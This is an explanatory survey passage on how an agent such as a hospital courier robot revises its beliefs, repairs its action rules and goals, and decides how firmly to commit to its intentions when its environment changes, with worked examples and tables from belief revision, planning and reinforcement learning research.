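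Neither theory provides a method for choosing which operation to use. Both take a sentence as input, and that sentence is "lift 1 is out" in all three rows of the table. Attaching times to the fluents helps only if the robot knows when the lift went out or can judge which times are likely.

Boutilier's solution is to look for the most plausible explanation. An explanation consists of a starting world, an event and an outcome, each with a rank, where 0 means unsurprising and higher numbers mean more surprising. The rank of the explanation is their sum:

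rank of explanation = rank of starting world + rank of event + rank of outcome

The robot believes whatever is true at the end of the lowest-ranked explanations. The numbers below are invented, and every outcome has rank 0.

| What the robot knows beforehand | Lift 1 was already out | Lift 2 was out, and lift 1 has gone out too | Conclusion about lift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns are rare | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Works |
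| Lift 1 is due for inspection | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Unknown |
| Breakdowns are rare, and lift 2 was probably the faulty one | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Out |

The robot reaches all three conclusions with one procedure, without choosing between revision and update first. Boutilier proves that AGM revision is the special case of this procedure in which no event can change the world. Update is the special case in which every starting world is either fully plausible or impossible.

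In *An Approach to Qualitative Belief Change Modulo Ontic Strength*, Rens and Kern-Isberner work on an alternative that mixes revision and update in proportion to the agent's confidence that each is appropriate. Someone still has to supply that confidence, as with Boutilier's ranks.

Boutilier's method also needs a list of events, which is a more serious limitation when a change is unanticipated. If no listed event can explain an observation, the robot's beliefs become inconsistent. A designer can prevent this by adding "miraculous" events that can cause anything, but a robot that attributes a broken lift to such an event learns nothing about why lifts fail. The paper leaves open how an agent should revise its beliefs about the events themselves.

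### The ordering after a revision

Repeated revision raises a further difficulty because the AGM postulates don't determine which possibilities are closest to an agent's beliefs after the first revision. In the hospital with one lift, the courier robot concluded from its own lateness that the lift was broken. Suppose an engineer now reports that the lift has been working all day. The robot has to judge whether "lift works, robot late" or "lift works, robot on time" is closer to its current beliefs. It can satisfy all eight postulates and still conclude that it arrived on time.

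Darwiche and Pearl's *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997) adds four postulates to prevent improper responses to a sequence of observations. In the table, K stands for the agent's beliefs together with their ordering, because two agents with the same beliefs can have different orderings. The equations mean only that the resulting beliefs are the same.

| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
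|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A more specific message makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant |
| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A message that contradicts the previous one cancels it |
| DP3 | If p ∈ K ∗ q, then p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, it still does so after the agent has learned p |
| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | If q alone would leave p possible, it still does so after the agent has learned p |

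These conditions restrict how the plausibility ranking of worlds can change when the agent learns p. The worlds in which p is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds in which p is false. A world in which p is true never becomes less plausible relative to one in which p is false.

DP2 is useful when the courier's clock turns out to have been fast. If the robot first learns that it is late and then that it is on time, it returns to its earlier belief that the lift works. Amnesic revision, which discards all old beliefs when a contradiction arises, would have lost that belief. Jin and Thielscher (2006) show in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that amnesic revision violates DP2 but satisfies the other three postulates.

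They also argue that the four postulates are too permissive, using an example from Darwiche and Pearl. Someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert examines it and reports that it is not a bird. The observer has no reason to stop believing that the animal is red, but would give up this belief under natural revision, a method of Boutilier's that satisfies all four postulates. Natural revision moves only the closest worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ordering unchanged. When the observer sees that the animal is red, the worlds where it is a red bird move to the front, but among the worlds where it is not a bird, those where it is red do not move up.

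Jin and Thielscher reply with an extra postulate, Independence:

If ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ q

Here p is "the animal is red" and q is "it is not a bird". Before seeing the color, the observer could have learned that the animal was not a bird without ruling out that it was red. Independence therefore requires the observer to keep believing that it is red after hearing from the expert. Independence doesn't apply to the courier, because the courier originally believed that it would be on time if the lift worked. The postulate therefore doesn't settle what the courier should believe after the engineer's report.

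DP2 can also be too strict. Suppose a dispatcher tells the robot "the lift works and the lab door is open", and a porter then says that the lift is out. Because the porter's message contradicts the dispatcher's, DP2 requires the robot to believe what it would have believed if it had heard only from the porter. If it had no other information about the door, it therefore stops believing that the door is open. The robot could avoid this by treating the dispatcher's message as two sentences, since Independence would then preserve its belief about the door. But its beliefs would then depend on how it divides up what it hears. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (2019) identifies a related conflict between the four postulates and Parikh's principle that revision should leave irrelevant beliefs alone.

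### Ranks

The courier has evidence from its clock and from the engineer, but no record of how much it trusts the clock. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, from the 1980s, can be used to keep one. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. An agent believes p if ¬p has a rank above 0, and that rank measures how firmly it believes p.

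To condition on p with firmness n, the agent calculates a new rank for each world w:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬p) + n, if p is false in w

The distances from the one-lift hospital can serve as ranks. "I am late" has rank 1 and "I am on time" has rank 0. When the robot learns that it is late, it therefore subtracts 1 from the ranks of the worlds in which it is late and adds n to the ranks of the others.

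| World | Before | After, with firmness 1 | After, with firmness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift works, robot on time | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Lift broken, robot late | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift works, robot late | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lift broken, robot on time | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In both cases the robot concludes that the lift is broken, but its beliefs differ after the engineer says that the lift works. With firmness 1, the two worlds with a working lift are tied at 1, so the robot no longer has a view on whether it is late. With firmness 3, it still believes that it is late. Each revision produces a new set of ranks, so the robot can repeat the procedure with the next message.

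Someone has to choose n. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, compares several rules for changing ranks, including this one with firmness fixed at 1, and argues that a new rule better captures the idea behind AGM. The new rule puts every world where the new sentence is false behind every world where it is true. For the courier this happens to give the same ranks as firmness 2, so the robot still believes that it is late. The rule removes the need to choose a number, but it treats a faint sensor reading and an engineer's signed report alike. Jin and Thielscher had already objected that ordering worlds this way is suitable only if the agent fully trusts the new evidence.

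### Bayesian conditioning

Bayesian conditioning is the corresponding rule for probabilities. When an agent learns e, the new probability of each sentence h is

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

Dividing by P(e) plays the same role as subtracting κ(p) in Spohn's rule. A rank is roughly an order of magnitude of improbability, so adding ranks is like multiplying probabilities.

The difference between revision and update also appears when beliefs are probabilities. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.5 to "only lift 1 out" and 0.5 to "only lift 2 out". If it revises by conditioning on "lift 1 is out", the probability of "only lift 1 out" rises to 1. If it instead updates by predicting the effect of an engineer locking lift 1, "only lift 1 out" keeps its 0.5 and the other 0.5 moves to "both out". Robots that track their surroundings with probabilities commonly alternate between the two, predicting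 the effect of each action and then conditioning on what their sensors detect.

Conditioning is undefined if P(e) is zero. Suppose the designer was so confident in the robot that both worlds in which it is late have probability 0. When the robot finds that it is late, the formula gives 0/0, and the old probabilities don't show whether a broken lift or some other cause is more likely. Ranks can record in advance which cause is more likely. The robot can be certain that it will be on time and still rank "lift broken, robot late" at 1 and "lift works, robot late" at 2. But Spohn's rule has the same problem if the designer declares a world impossible by giving it no finite rank.

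A Bayesian can answer that no designer should give zero probability to anything that might happen. This works for the courier's four worlds, though it means the robot is never completely certain of anything that could be false. It doesn't work for every set of possibilities. If the robot could be at any point along a corridor, for instance, only countably many of those points can have a positive probability.

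Giving every world a positive probability also doesn't help with a possibility missing from the model, because conditioning only redistributes probability among worlds already in it. If the courier robot has no term for a lift that a surgical team has reserved, it assigns no probability to "the lift is reserved", not even zero. A designer could add a world called "something else", but the robot couldn't use it to predict anything without knowing how likely each observation would be in that world. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal for assigning probabilities after an agent discovers new possibilities and its vocabulary changes.

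### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

All these methods describe one agent revising its beliefs about its surroundings. Suppose a porter privately tells the courier that lift 1 is out of service, while the dispatcher still believes it works. The courier should change its belief about the lift but not its belief about what the dispatcher thinks. Otherwise it might wait for the dispatcher to reroute it.

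*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) examines such cases using a Kripke model, a set of worlds connected by arrows. Each agent has its own arrows, which lead from a world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. Following one agent's arrows and then another's shows what the first agent believes about the second's beliefs.

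Thielscher and Son copy the model when an agent expands its beliefs, because deleting every world in which lift 1 works would change the dispatcher's beliefs as well as the courier's. The courier's arrows now lead into the copy, where they no longer reach worlds in which lift 1 works. The dispatcher's arrows lead into the original, so its beliefs stay the same. If the courier had already ruled out every world in which lift 1 was out, it would have no arrows left and its beliefs would be inconsistent, so it would need revision instead of expansion.

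Thielscher and Son generalize the AGM postulates to several agents and show that a multi-agent version of amnesic revision satisfies all of them. The AGM postulates are therefore weak for several agents too. The multi-agent version also satisfies all but one of the generalized Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Thielscher and Son also develop a more sophisticated operator, but satisfying all the postulates for repeated revision remains difficult when one model has to represent every agent's beliefs about the others.

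## Repairing the rules that predict what actions do

In change C, the lab door stays shut when the courier robot swipes its badge, because the robot's rule for swiping leaves out the new code. In the terms Goel and colleagues use for their test environments, the transition dynamics have changed, meaning that the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. The robot sees only one transition at a time and must work out from these how to edit the rule. A dead badge would also keep the door shut, but telling a wrong rule from a wrong belief is a separate problem, so we assume for now that the robot knows its badge works.

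### One failure fits many repairs

The robot has used a keypad at the pharmacy, so it already has an action "key in code", which requires the fluent "knows code" and makes the fluent "code entered" true. Suppose the lab uses the same code. When the robot swipes its badge without keying in the code, the facts are these:

- State before: on lab floor, carrying sample, lift works, knows code
- Predicted state after: the same, plus "door open"
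- Observed state after: the same as before

The edits that could repair a rule depend on how the observation differs from the prediction.

| What the robot observes | Edits that would account for it |
|---|---|
| The action does nothing, though the rule predicted an effect | Add a precondition, or delete the effect |
| The action works, though one of its preconditions did not hold | Remove that precondition, which relaxes the rule |
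| The action changes something that the rule does not mention | Add an effect |

At the lab door, the robot could delete "door open" from the effects of swiping. It would then believe that swiping does nothing, and would have no plan for getting into the lab. It could instead add a precondition to swiping, assuming that an action has no effect when its preconditions don't hold. Any condition that was not met when the robot swiped would explain the failure. The courier now has eight fluents, and each supplies one such condition. For example, "code entered" was false and "carrying sample" was true, so swiping might require the first to be true or the second to be false. One of the eight conditions contradicts the existing precondition that the robot is on the lab floor, which leaves seven hypotheses, including that the badge reader works only when the lift is broken. Combinations of conditions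 add many more.

A second attempt is informative if the robot changes only one thing. Suppose it keys in the code, swipes again, and the door opens. All the preconditions for swiping must have held this time, and at least one must have been missing the first time. Only "code entered" differs between the attempts, so it must be the missing precondition. The robot still can't tell whether swiping also requires something that held both times, such as carrying a sample, until it swipes without one.

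Observations made before a rule changed can mislead the robot. Yesterday the badge alone opened this door, but today it failed, even though the robot was in exactly the same state. If the robot treats both results as evidence about one unchanging door, no precondition can explain them, because the same state led to different results. The robot has to accept that the rule has changed and stop relying on what it saw yesterday. The distinction between revision and update therefore applies to rules as well as facts. The planning methods described next take their evidence as given, so someone has to remove outdated observations first.

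### Searching for the smallest repair

Planning researchers call this task model repair, and Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati surveyed work on it in 2025. The usual input is a flawed model and a set of constraints that the repaired model must satisfy. In most methods the constraints are plans. The repaired model must predict success for plans that work in the real world, called positive plans, and failure for plans that don't, called negative plans.

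Suppose the courier robot has deleted "door open" from the effects of swiping. A nurse then shows it a positive plan: ride the lift, key in the code, swipe the badge, hand over the sample. In the robot's model, this plan fails at the last step because nothing has opened the door. Any one of four edits would fix that. The robot could add "door open" to the effects of any of the first three actions, or drop the requirement that the door be open for a handover.

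A longer plan may fail in the model for several reasons, each with its own set of possible edits, and a repair must include at least one edit from every set. This is the hitting-set problem, and kernel contraction has the same structure, with sentences in place of edits. Finding a smallest solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but typical cases can be much easier. Researchers who applied the approach to a benchmark of flawed planning models found an optimal repair within one second for all but one model.

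The smallest repair is not always the correct one. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) search for optimal repairs that make positive plans (those known to work) succeed in the model and negative plans (those known to fail) fail. The courier's negative plan is the one it has already tried, delivering the sample by riding the lift and swiping its badge without a code. Three of the four edits would make that plan work in the model, so they are eliminated. The fourth, that keying in the code opens the door, satisfies both constraints but is false, because the door needs the badge too. The correct repair takes two edits, restoring "door open" as an effect of swiping and adding "code entered" as a precondition, so a search for the smallest repair misses it.

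If the robot had kept its original rule for swiping, the correct repair would have needed only one edit, adding the new precondition. The size of a repair therefore depends on the model the robot starts from. Even then, adding "code entered" to the preconditions of handing over the sample would fit both plans equally well. A plan's outcome shows whether the whole sequence worked but not which step failed, so the robot would do better to use its observation that the door stayed shut after the swipe.

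Sheng and Bercher point out in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* that a finite list of plans also can't capture a pattern shared by all solutions. They state constraints in linear temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. A single constraint, such as "the lab door never opens before someone has entered the code", covers infinitely many plans.

Some methods repair a model without any evidence of this kind. Pozanco and colleagues describe one that tries to make an unsolvable planning problem solvable by editing the actions while it solves the problem. This could help a designer who forgot to list an effect. It would be a bad way for the courier to learn about the door, because the method could easily make the delivery possible in the model by no longer requiring an open door for the handover. The robot would then plan to hand over the sample through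 a closed door.

### Acting on an uncertain repair

The courier doesn't have to settle on one repair before it acts. Suppose it gives probability 0.4 to the hypothesis that the door needs a code, and 0.6 to the hypothesis that the badge reader is broken and swiping does nothing. Trying the code takes one minute and calling a porter takes eight. If the robot tries the code first and calls a porter only if that fails, the expected time is

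1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8 minutes

If it commits to the likelier repair, it calls the porter immediately and takes eight minutes.

*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) measured how much committing to one repair too early raises a controller's costs, using 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and each stage accepts only some combinations of four on-off settings. The controller starts with a wrong rule for what the stages accept and six observations of each stage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used these observations to propose a repair to the rule. One controller committed to that repair. Another gave it half the probability and spread the other half evenly over all the repairs that fitted the observations. The second controller's costs were 2.14 percent lower.

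In one recorded task, 20 repairs for the first stage and nine for the second still fitted the evidence. The committed controller abandoned the device and used a backup with a cost of 8, while a controller that spread its belief evenly over all the compatible repairs found a working route with a cost of 3.25. Hwang and Won chose this task as an illustration, and the average saving was far smaller. The language model's guess was of limited use. When the controller used the same devices repeatedly and learned from each run, spreading belief evenly over the compatible repairs led to lower costs than giving half of it to the model's proposal. The hidden rules in this experiment never change, so an observation that eliminates a repair eliminates it for good, which the courier can't assume.

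### An agent that repairs its rules and then retrains

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It learns a policy, often a neural network, that determines which action to take in each state. If the environment's rules change, the agent keeps taking the old actions until further training alters the policy.

Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, give an agent explicit rules alongside its policy so that it can cope with house rules in games such as *Monopoly*. When the rules predict the next state badly, the agent searches through rule sets that differ slightly from its current one. It can add a precondition, relax a rule by removing preconditions, or add a new rule. It stops when it finds a rule set whose prediction is close enough to what happened, then retrains its policy by playing simulated games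 under the repaired rules.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) develops this idea into an agent called WorldCloner, which can repair a rule after a single observation. Each rule consists of an action, the range of states in which the rule applies, and the change the action produces. For a numerical feature such as the agent's column on a grid, the range is an interval. After each step, the agent compares what happened with its rules, and there are four cases.

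1. A rule covers the state and predicted the change correctly. The agent leaves it alone.
2. A rule has the right action and the right change but doesn't cover the state. The agent relaxes the rule by widening its range just enough to include the state.
3. A rule covers the state but predicted a different change. The agent splits the rule's range and accounts for the new observation separately.
4. No rule fits. The agent creates one that covers only this state.

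Suppose the agent has moved forward successfully from columns 2 and 6. Its rule for moving forward now covers columns 2 to 6, including three it has never tried. If it bumps into a pillar when moving forward from column 4, it splits the range into 2–3 and 5–6, and adds a rule that moving forward from column 4 has no effect. Relaxing a rule in this way is therefore a guess about untried cases, which the agent corrects if it proves wrong. The agent doesn't need its past observations to edit a rule, so earlier successes can't prevent a repair.

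Once its policy is good enough, WorldCloner stops learning and only checks its predictions. It resumes learning when a rule fails twice in a row or when its predictions keep failing in the same state. It then trains its policy on 60 percent real experience and 40 percent experience simulated with the repaired rules. The agent did not regain its full performance when the simulated share was larger.

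Balloch tested WorldCloner in NovGrid, a simulated grid world of keys, doors and lava. NovGrid alters the world partway through training without notifying the agent, and includes 11 ready-made changes. Balloch compared WorldCloner with two other agents, PPO and DreamerV2. PPO learns a policy without a model of the world. DreamerV2 learns a neural-network model of the world and trains its policy entirely on experience simulated by that model. The table shows how many steps each agent took in the changed world to reach 95 percent of its final performance there, averaged over three runs.

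| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO every time. It matched DreamerV2 when the lava became deadly, but needed nearly twice as many steps when the key changed. It still used far less computation after the key changed, updating its policy 1.63 million times compared with DreamerV2's 382 million.

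The new key closely resembles the courier's coded door. WorldCloner discards its old rule within a few failed attempts to unlock the door but needs almost a million steps to recover, so repairing the rule can't be the slow part. From the repaired rules, the agent can learn only that the yellow key no longer works. It still has to find the blue key by exploring, then retrain a policy built around the yellow one. The courier's task is easier because the courier makes a new plan from its rules each time. Once "code entered" is a precondition for swiping, its next plan will include entering the code.

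Harmless lava poses a different problem because the old route still works. WorldCloner and PPO took more than 25,000 steps to begin reacting, and DreamerV2 had not found the shortcut after 2.5 million. The courier robot would face the same problem if the lab later switched off the keypad requirement. A missing precondition makes an action fail, but here the door would keep opening, so the robot would see no discrepancy and would keep wasting time on entering the code.

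These results come from small, deterministic grids in which the software gives WorldCloner's rule learner ready-made features such as "door locked". Balloch notes that the method has no performance guarantees and that a complicated physical machine could require a very large number of rules.

### Why a new goal can be cheaper than a new rule

WorldCloner has to retrain because its policy contains conclusions drawn from the old rules. Another kind of learning agent stores its conclusions in a form that shows which ones a change makes obsolete.

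Let r be a list of the rewards in each state. Let P be a matrix whose entry P(i, j) is the probability that the agent moves from state i to state j in one step, given the way it currently behaves. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. (This γ has nothing to do with the transition function that had the same symbol earlier.) The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. For all states together,

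V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + ...

Everything after the first term is γP times the whole series, so

V = r + γPV

Moving γPV to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse of I − γP exists because γ is less than 1, and therefore

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

*Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals could learn about several types of reward, uses the usual name for this inverse, the successor matrix M, and also writes it as the series I + γP + γ²P² + ... M(i, j) is the expected number of times an agent starting in state i will visit state j, with later visits discounted. The equation V = Mr thus separates where the agent will go (M) from the reward it will get there (r). An agent that uses the successor representation stores M and r and multiplies them when it needs to compare its options.

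For example, a courier that learns this way can start with either of two lifts. Lift 1 leads to corridor 3, which leads to lab 5. Lift 2 leads to corridor 4, which leads to lab 6. Delivering to lab 5 earns 10, delivering to lab 6 earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Row 1 of M contains 1 for lift 1, 0.9 for corridor 3, 0.81 for lab 5, and zeros elsewhere. The value of lift 1 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the value of lift 2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

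Now suppose the two labs swap rewards. The courier changes two numbers in r and multiplies again. This gives the correct new values, 0.81 for lift 1 and 8.1 for lift 2, without the robot having to ride either lift.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same but builders reroute the corridors, so that corridor 3 leads to lab 6 and corridor 4 to lab 5. The robot learns this on trips that start in the corridors. The standard learning rule updates only the row of M for the state the agent has just left, so the robot corrects rows 3 and 4, but rows 1 and 2 still contain the old destinations. The robot therefore still values lift 1 at 8.1 and chooses it, although lift 1 now leads to the lab where a delivery earns 1.

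The table compares this agent with a model-free agent, which stores only the values V, and a model-based agent, which stores P and r and calculates the values when it needs them. Each cell gives an agent's values for lift 1 and lift 2 before it has ridden either lift again.

| Change | Correct values | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |
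| Corridors rerouted | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

An agent that uses the successor representation can adapt easily to a new goal, but not to a new rule. Even a new goal is easy only if it lies somewhere the agent already tends to go, because P depends on the agent's own choices as well as on the building. Suppose corridor 4 also has a turning to lab 7, which the robot never takes because there has never been a reward there. M(2, 7) is then zero. If a delivery to lab 7 starts to earn 20, the robot multiplies 20 by zero and still prefers lift 1, although going by lift 2 to lab 7 would be worth 16.2. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, call this kind of change policy revaluation.

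Model-based agents avoid both problems by recalculating everything from single steps, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. The original courier is model-based because it plans with explicit rules. An agent can also keep M and update it from a model or from memory. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of methods that build model-based computation on the successor representation. For example, after learning where corridor 3 now leads, the robot could replay the step from lift 1 to corridor 3 in memory and correct row 1 without making the trip.

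Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough to correct the matrix. If the robot knows that corridor 3 now leads to lab 6 instead of lab 5, it can correct row 1 by moving γ × M(1, 3) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the column for lab 5 to the column for lab 6. This is simple because neither lab leads back to the corridor. The obstacle is therefore the learning rule, which requires the agent to repeat the whole journey. To correct the matrix without doing so, the agent needs a separate record of single steps, much like a planner's rules.

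### The same comparison in people

Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran this six-state test on people in 2017. Each of 58 participants played 20 games. In each game they saw two sequences of three pictures, which ended in different rewards, and learned which first picture led to the larger reward. They then saw the sequences only from the middle pictures onward. In some games the rewards had been swapped, and in others each middle picture now led to the other's final picture. Finally, participants rated their preference between the two first pictures, without having seen either sequence again from the start.

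A change of rewards and a change of links should each reverse a participant's preference. Researchers had traditionally taken adjusting to either as evidence of model-based learning, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. But participants adjusted their preferences more after a change of rewards than after a change of links (p < 0.01), and took longer to answer after a change of links. A purely model-based or purely model-free learner would show no such difference. Participants also adjusted more after a change of links than in control games where nothing had changed, which an agent relying only on the successor representation could not do. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the successor representation with model-based calculation. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, supported this conclusion.

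People might instead use an ordinary model and learn new rewards faster than new links. Musial and colleagues tested this possibility with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, who navigated a ten-state environment set in a virtual bar or apartment. Standard model-based learning, model-free learning and mixtures of the two could not explain the results. A model-based learner with a higher learning rate for rewards could still explain them, but Musial and colleagues think it more likely that people use a form of the successor representation based on random choices. This representation would have a positive entry for lab 7, because someone choosing at random would sometimes end up there. In simulations of the ten-state task, the standard successor representation produced the expected pattern only when the agent discounted later rewards heavily, so it fits less neatly than the six-state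 example suggests.

### When the vocabulary lacks the missing condition

All these repairs use terms the agent already has. Balloch assumes that the number of actions and the format of the observations stay the same after a change. A successor matrix has rows only for the states its designer or its learning method has distinguished. Peng and colleagues' agent can add previously unseen entities and relations to its rules, but it extracts them from game observations where they already appear in a usable form.

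Suppose a courier robot has never encountered a keypad and has no fluents for knowing or entering a code. Without them, five of the seven single preconditions that could explain the shut door remain, and all five are wrong. It might test one by putting down its sample and swiping again. Eventually it would run out of conditions to test and conclude that swiping does nothing.

If a nurse has sometimes just entered the code when the robot arrives, the robot finds that swiping works on some days and not on others, even though all its fluents have the same values on those days. WorldCloner's rules can allow for this, because several rules can share the same preconditions and have different effects, each with its own probability. Balloch's example is a sticky lock that may take several tries. If a nurse had entered the code on three occasions out of ten, the robot would learn that swiping opens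 the door with probability 0.3. That figure would be accurate, and no edit in the robot's current vocabulary could improve on it. The robot would keep swiping its badge and never try the keypad.

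## Keeping, suspending and dropping goals

In change D, the courier robot is on its way to Lab 2 when the ward withdraws its order and asks for antibiotics from the pharmacy instead. The robot can keep its beliefs and rules, and only has to drop one goal and adopt another.

A robot that always obeyed the latest message could manage this, but it might never finish anything. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) begin *Intention as Commitment toward Time* with a household robot like this, Bobby. Bobby sets off to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, and is about to start mopping when a friend wants snow cleared off a car. After a software update, Bobby keeps its commitments but puts each one off until the last moment, so any delay makes it miss the deadline. A third version acts promptly but can't reschedule. It starts cleaning at noon, is still cleaning at two o'clock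 when it should be buying food, and never cooks dinner.

### Persistent goals

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. In his theory, an intention is a partial plan that the agent has committed to carrying out. Commitment saves effort because the agent doesn't have to weigh every option again at every step.

Cohen and Levesque formalized part of this theory in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is false now, wants p to become true later, and will keep wanting this until it believes either that p is true or that p can never become true. They call an agent that can drop a goal only in these two cases fanatically committed. In a relativized commitment, the agent holds the goal for a reason q, and can also drop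 the goal if it comes to believe that q is false.

For the courier, p is "the sample is in Lab 2". When the ward withdraws its order, the sample is not yet in Lab 2 and the robot could still take it there, so a fanatically committed courier keeps going. If the robot also has the reason "the ward wants the sample in Lab 2", it learns from the ward's message that this reason is now false and can stop. This works only if the designer attached the right reason. If the recorded reason is "a doctor requested a blood test", it may still be true after the ward says it no longer needs the delivery.

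An agent can drop a goal p as achieved only if it believes that p is already true, not just that p will become true. Drew McDermott described the failure that can otherwise result in 1982 as the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent forms a plan, predicts that the plan will succeed, concludes that the problem is taken care of, and drops the plan. For example, a courier that made this mistake would stop in the corridor as soon as it had worked out how to reach the lab.

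Keeping a goal until it is achieved also suits only some goals. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) distinguish several types in *Goals in Agent Systems*. An achievement goal, such as getting the sample to Lab 2, ends once the agent reaches the right state. A maintenance goal, such as keeping the sample cold, does not end when the sample is cold, because the sample would soon warm up if the agent dropped the goal then. The goal can instead include its own end condition, as in "keep the sample cold until it is in the lab", or it can be reactive, so that the agent cools the sample whenever it becomes too warm.

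### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) as three separate attitudes and defines three commitment strategies.

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until | After the ward withdraws its order |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved it | The courier keeps going to Lab 2 |
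| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it can | The courier keeps going to Lab 2 |
| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal | The courier can stop |

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one of their axioms requires every intention to end eventually, and a blind intention can end only when the agent believes it has succeeded. They note that the proof doesn't use the axiom connecting intentions to actions. Another axiom requires an agent to believe that whatever it intends is achievable. A blindly committed courier with a broken lift and no other route would therefore have to keep believing that it could reach the lab, and eventually believe that it had reached it.

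They compare single-minded agents with Cohen and Levesque's fanatical ones, but the definitions differ when the agent is unsure. A single-minded agent can give up as soon as it stops believing success is possible, whereas a fanatical one must believe success is impossible before it can give up. Suppose the courier hears a doubtful report that the only lift is out of order, and no longer has a view on whether it can get to the lab. It can drop the delivery if it is single-minded, but not if it is fanatical.

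An agent can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a courier would switch to the antibiotics when the ward did, but once it had chosen to take lift 1 to the pharmacy, it would not reconsider just because lift 2 had arrived first.

Only the open-minded strategy handles change D. Under this strategy, the courier stops when the delivery is no longer one of its goals, but the axiom doesn't resolve the hard part of the problem, which is determining when the courier should drop a goal.

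### How often to reconsider

Even an open-minded agent must decide when to check whether its goals have changed. Checking takes time, and the world may change again in the meantime. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simulated grid called Tileworld. An agent there earns points by moving tiles into holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which reconsider only after finishing their current plan, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity, and showed that commitment can be effective.

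Martha Pollack, whose group had built Tileworld, repeated and extended these experiments in a version where the agent also had to keep itself fuelled and build stockpiles of tiles, and scored more for tiles whose shape matched the hole. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack describes commitment as a filter. The agent ignores new options that conflict with its existing goals, unless an option looks important enough to trigger a preset override. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

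More committed agents tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment had no effect. The table compares the most and least committed agents at six of the 11 rates. The t statistic measures the difference between their average scores relative to the random variation between trials, so it shows how clear the difference is, not how large.

| Rate of change | t statistic | Significance |
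|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | p < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | p < 0.25 |

The advantage also grew with the rate of change, peaked and then fell, but never became negative. According to Pollack, few new options turn up in a slow world and the agent has time to think about all of them, so a filter helps little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to respond, so the filter helps more. But missing an opportunity also matters more in a faster world, because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks and each success counts for more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

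These results show that the best policy depends on the environment, which is a problem for a designer who must choose one in advance. A hospital couldn't use the specific numbers, because they come from a deliberately artificial world and the position of the peak depends on how long an agent takes to think.

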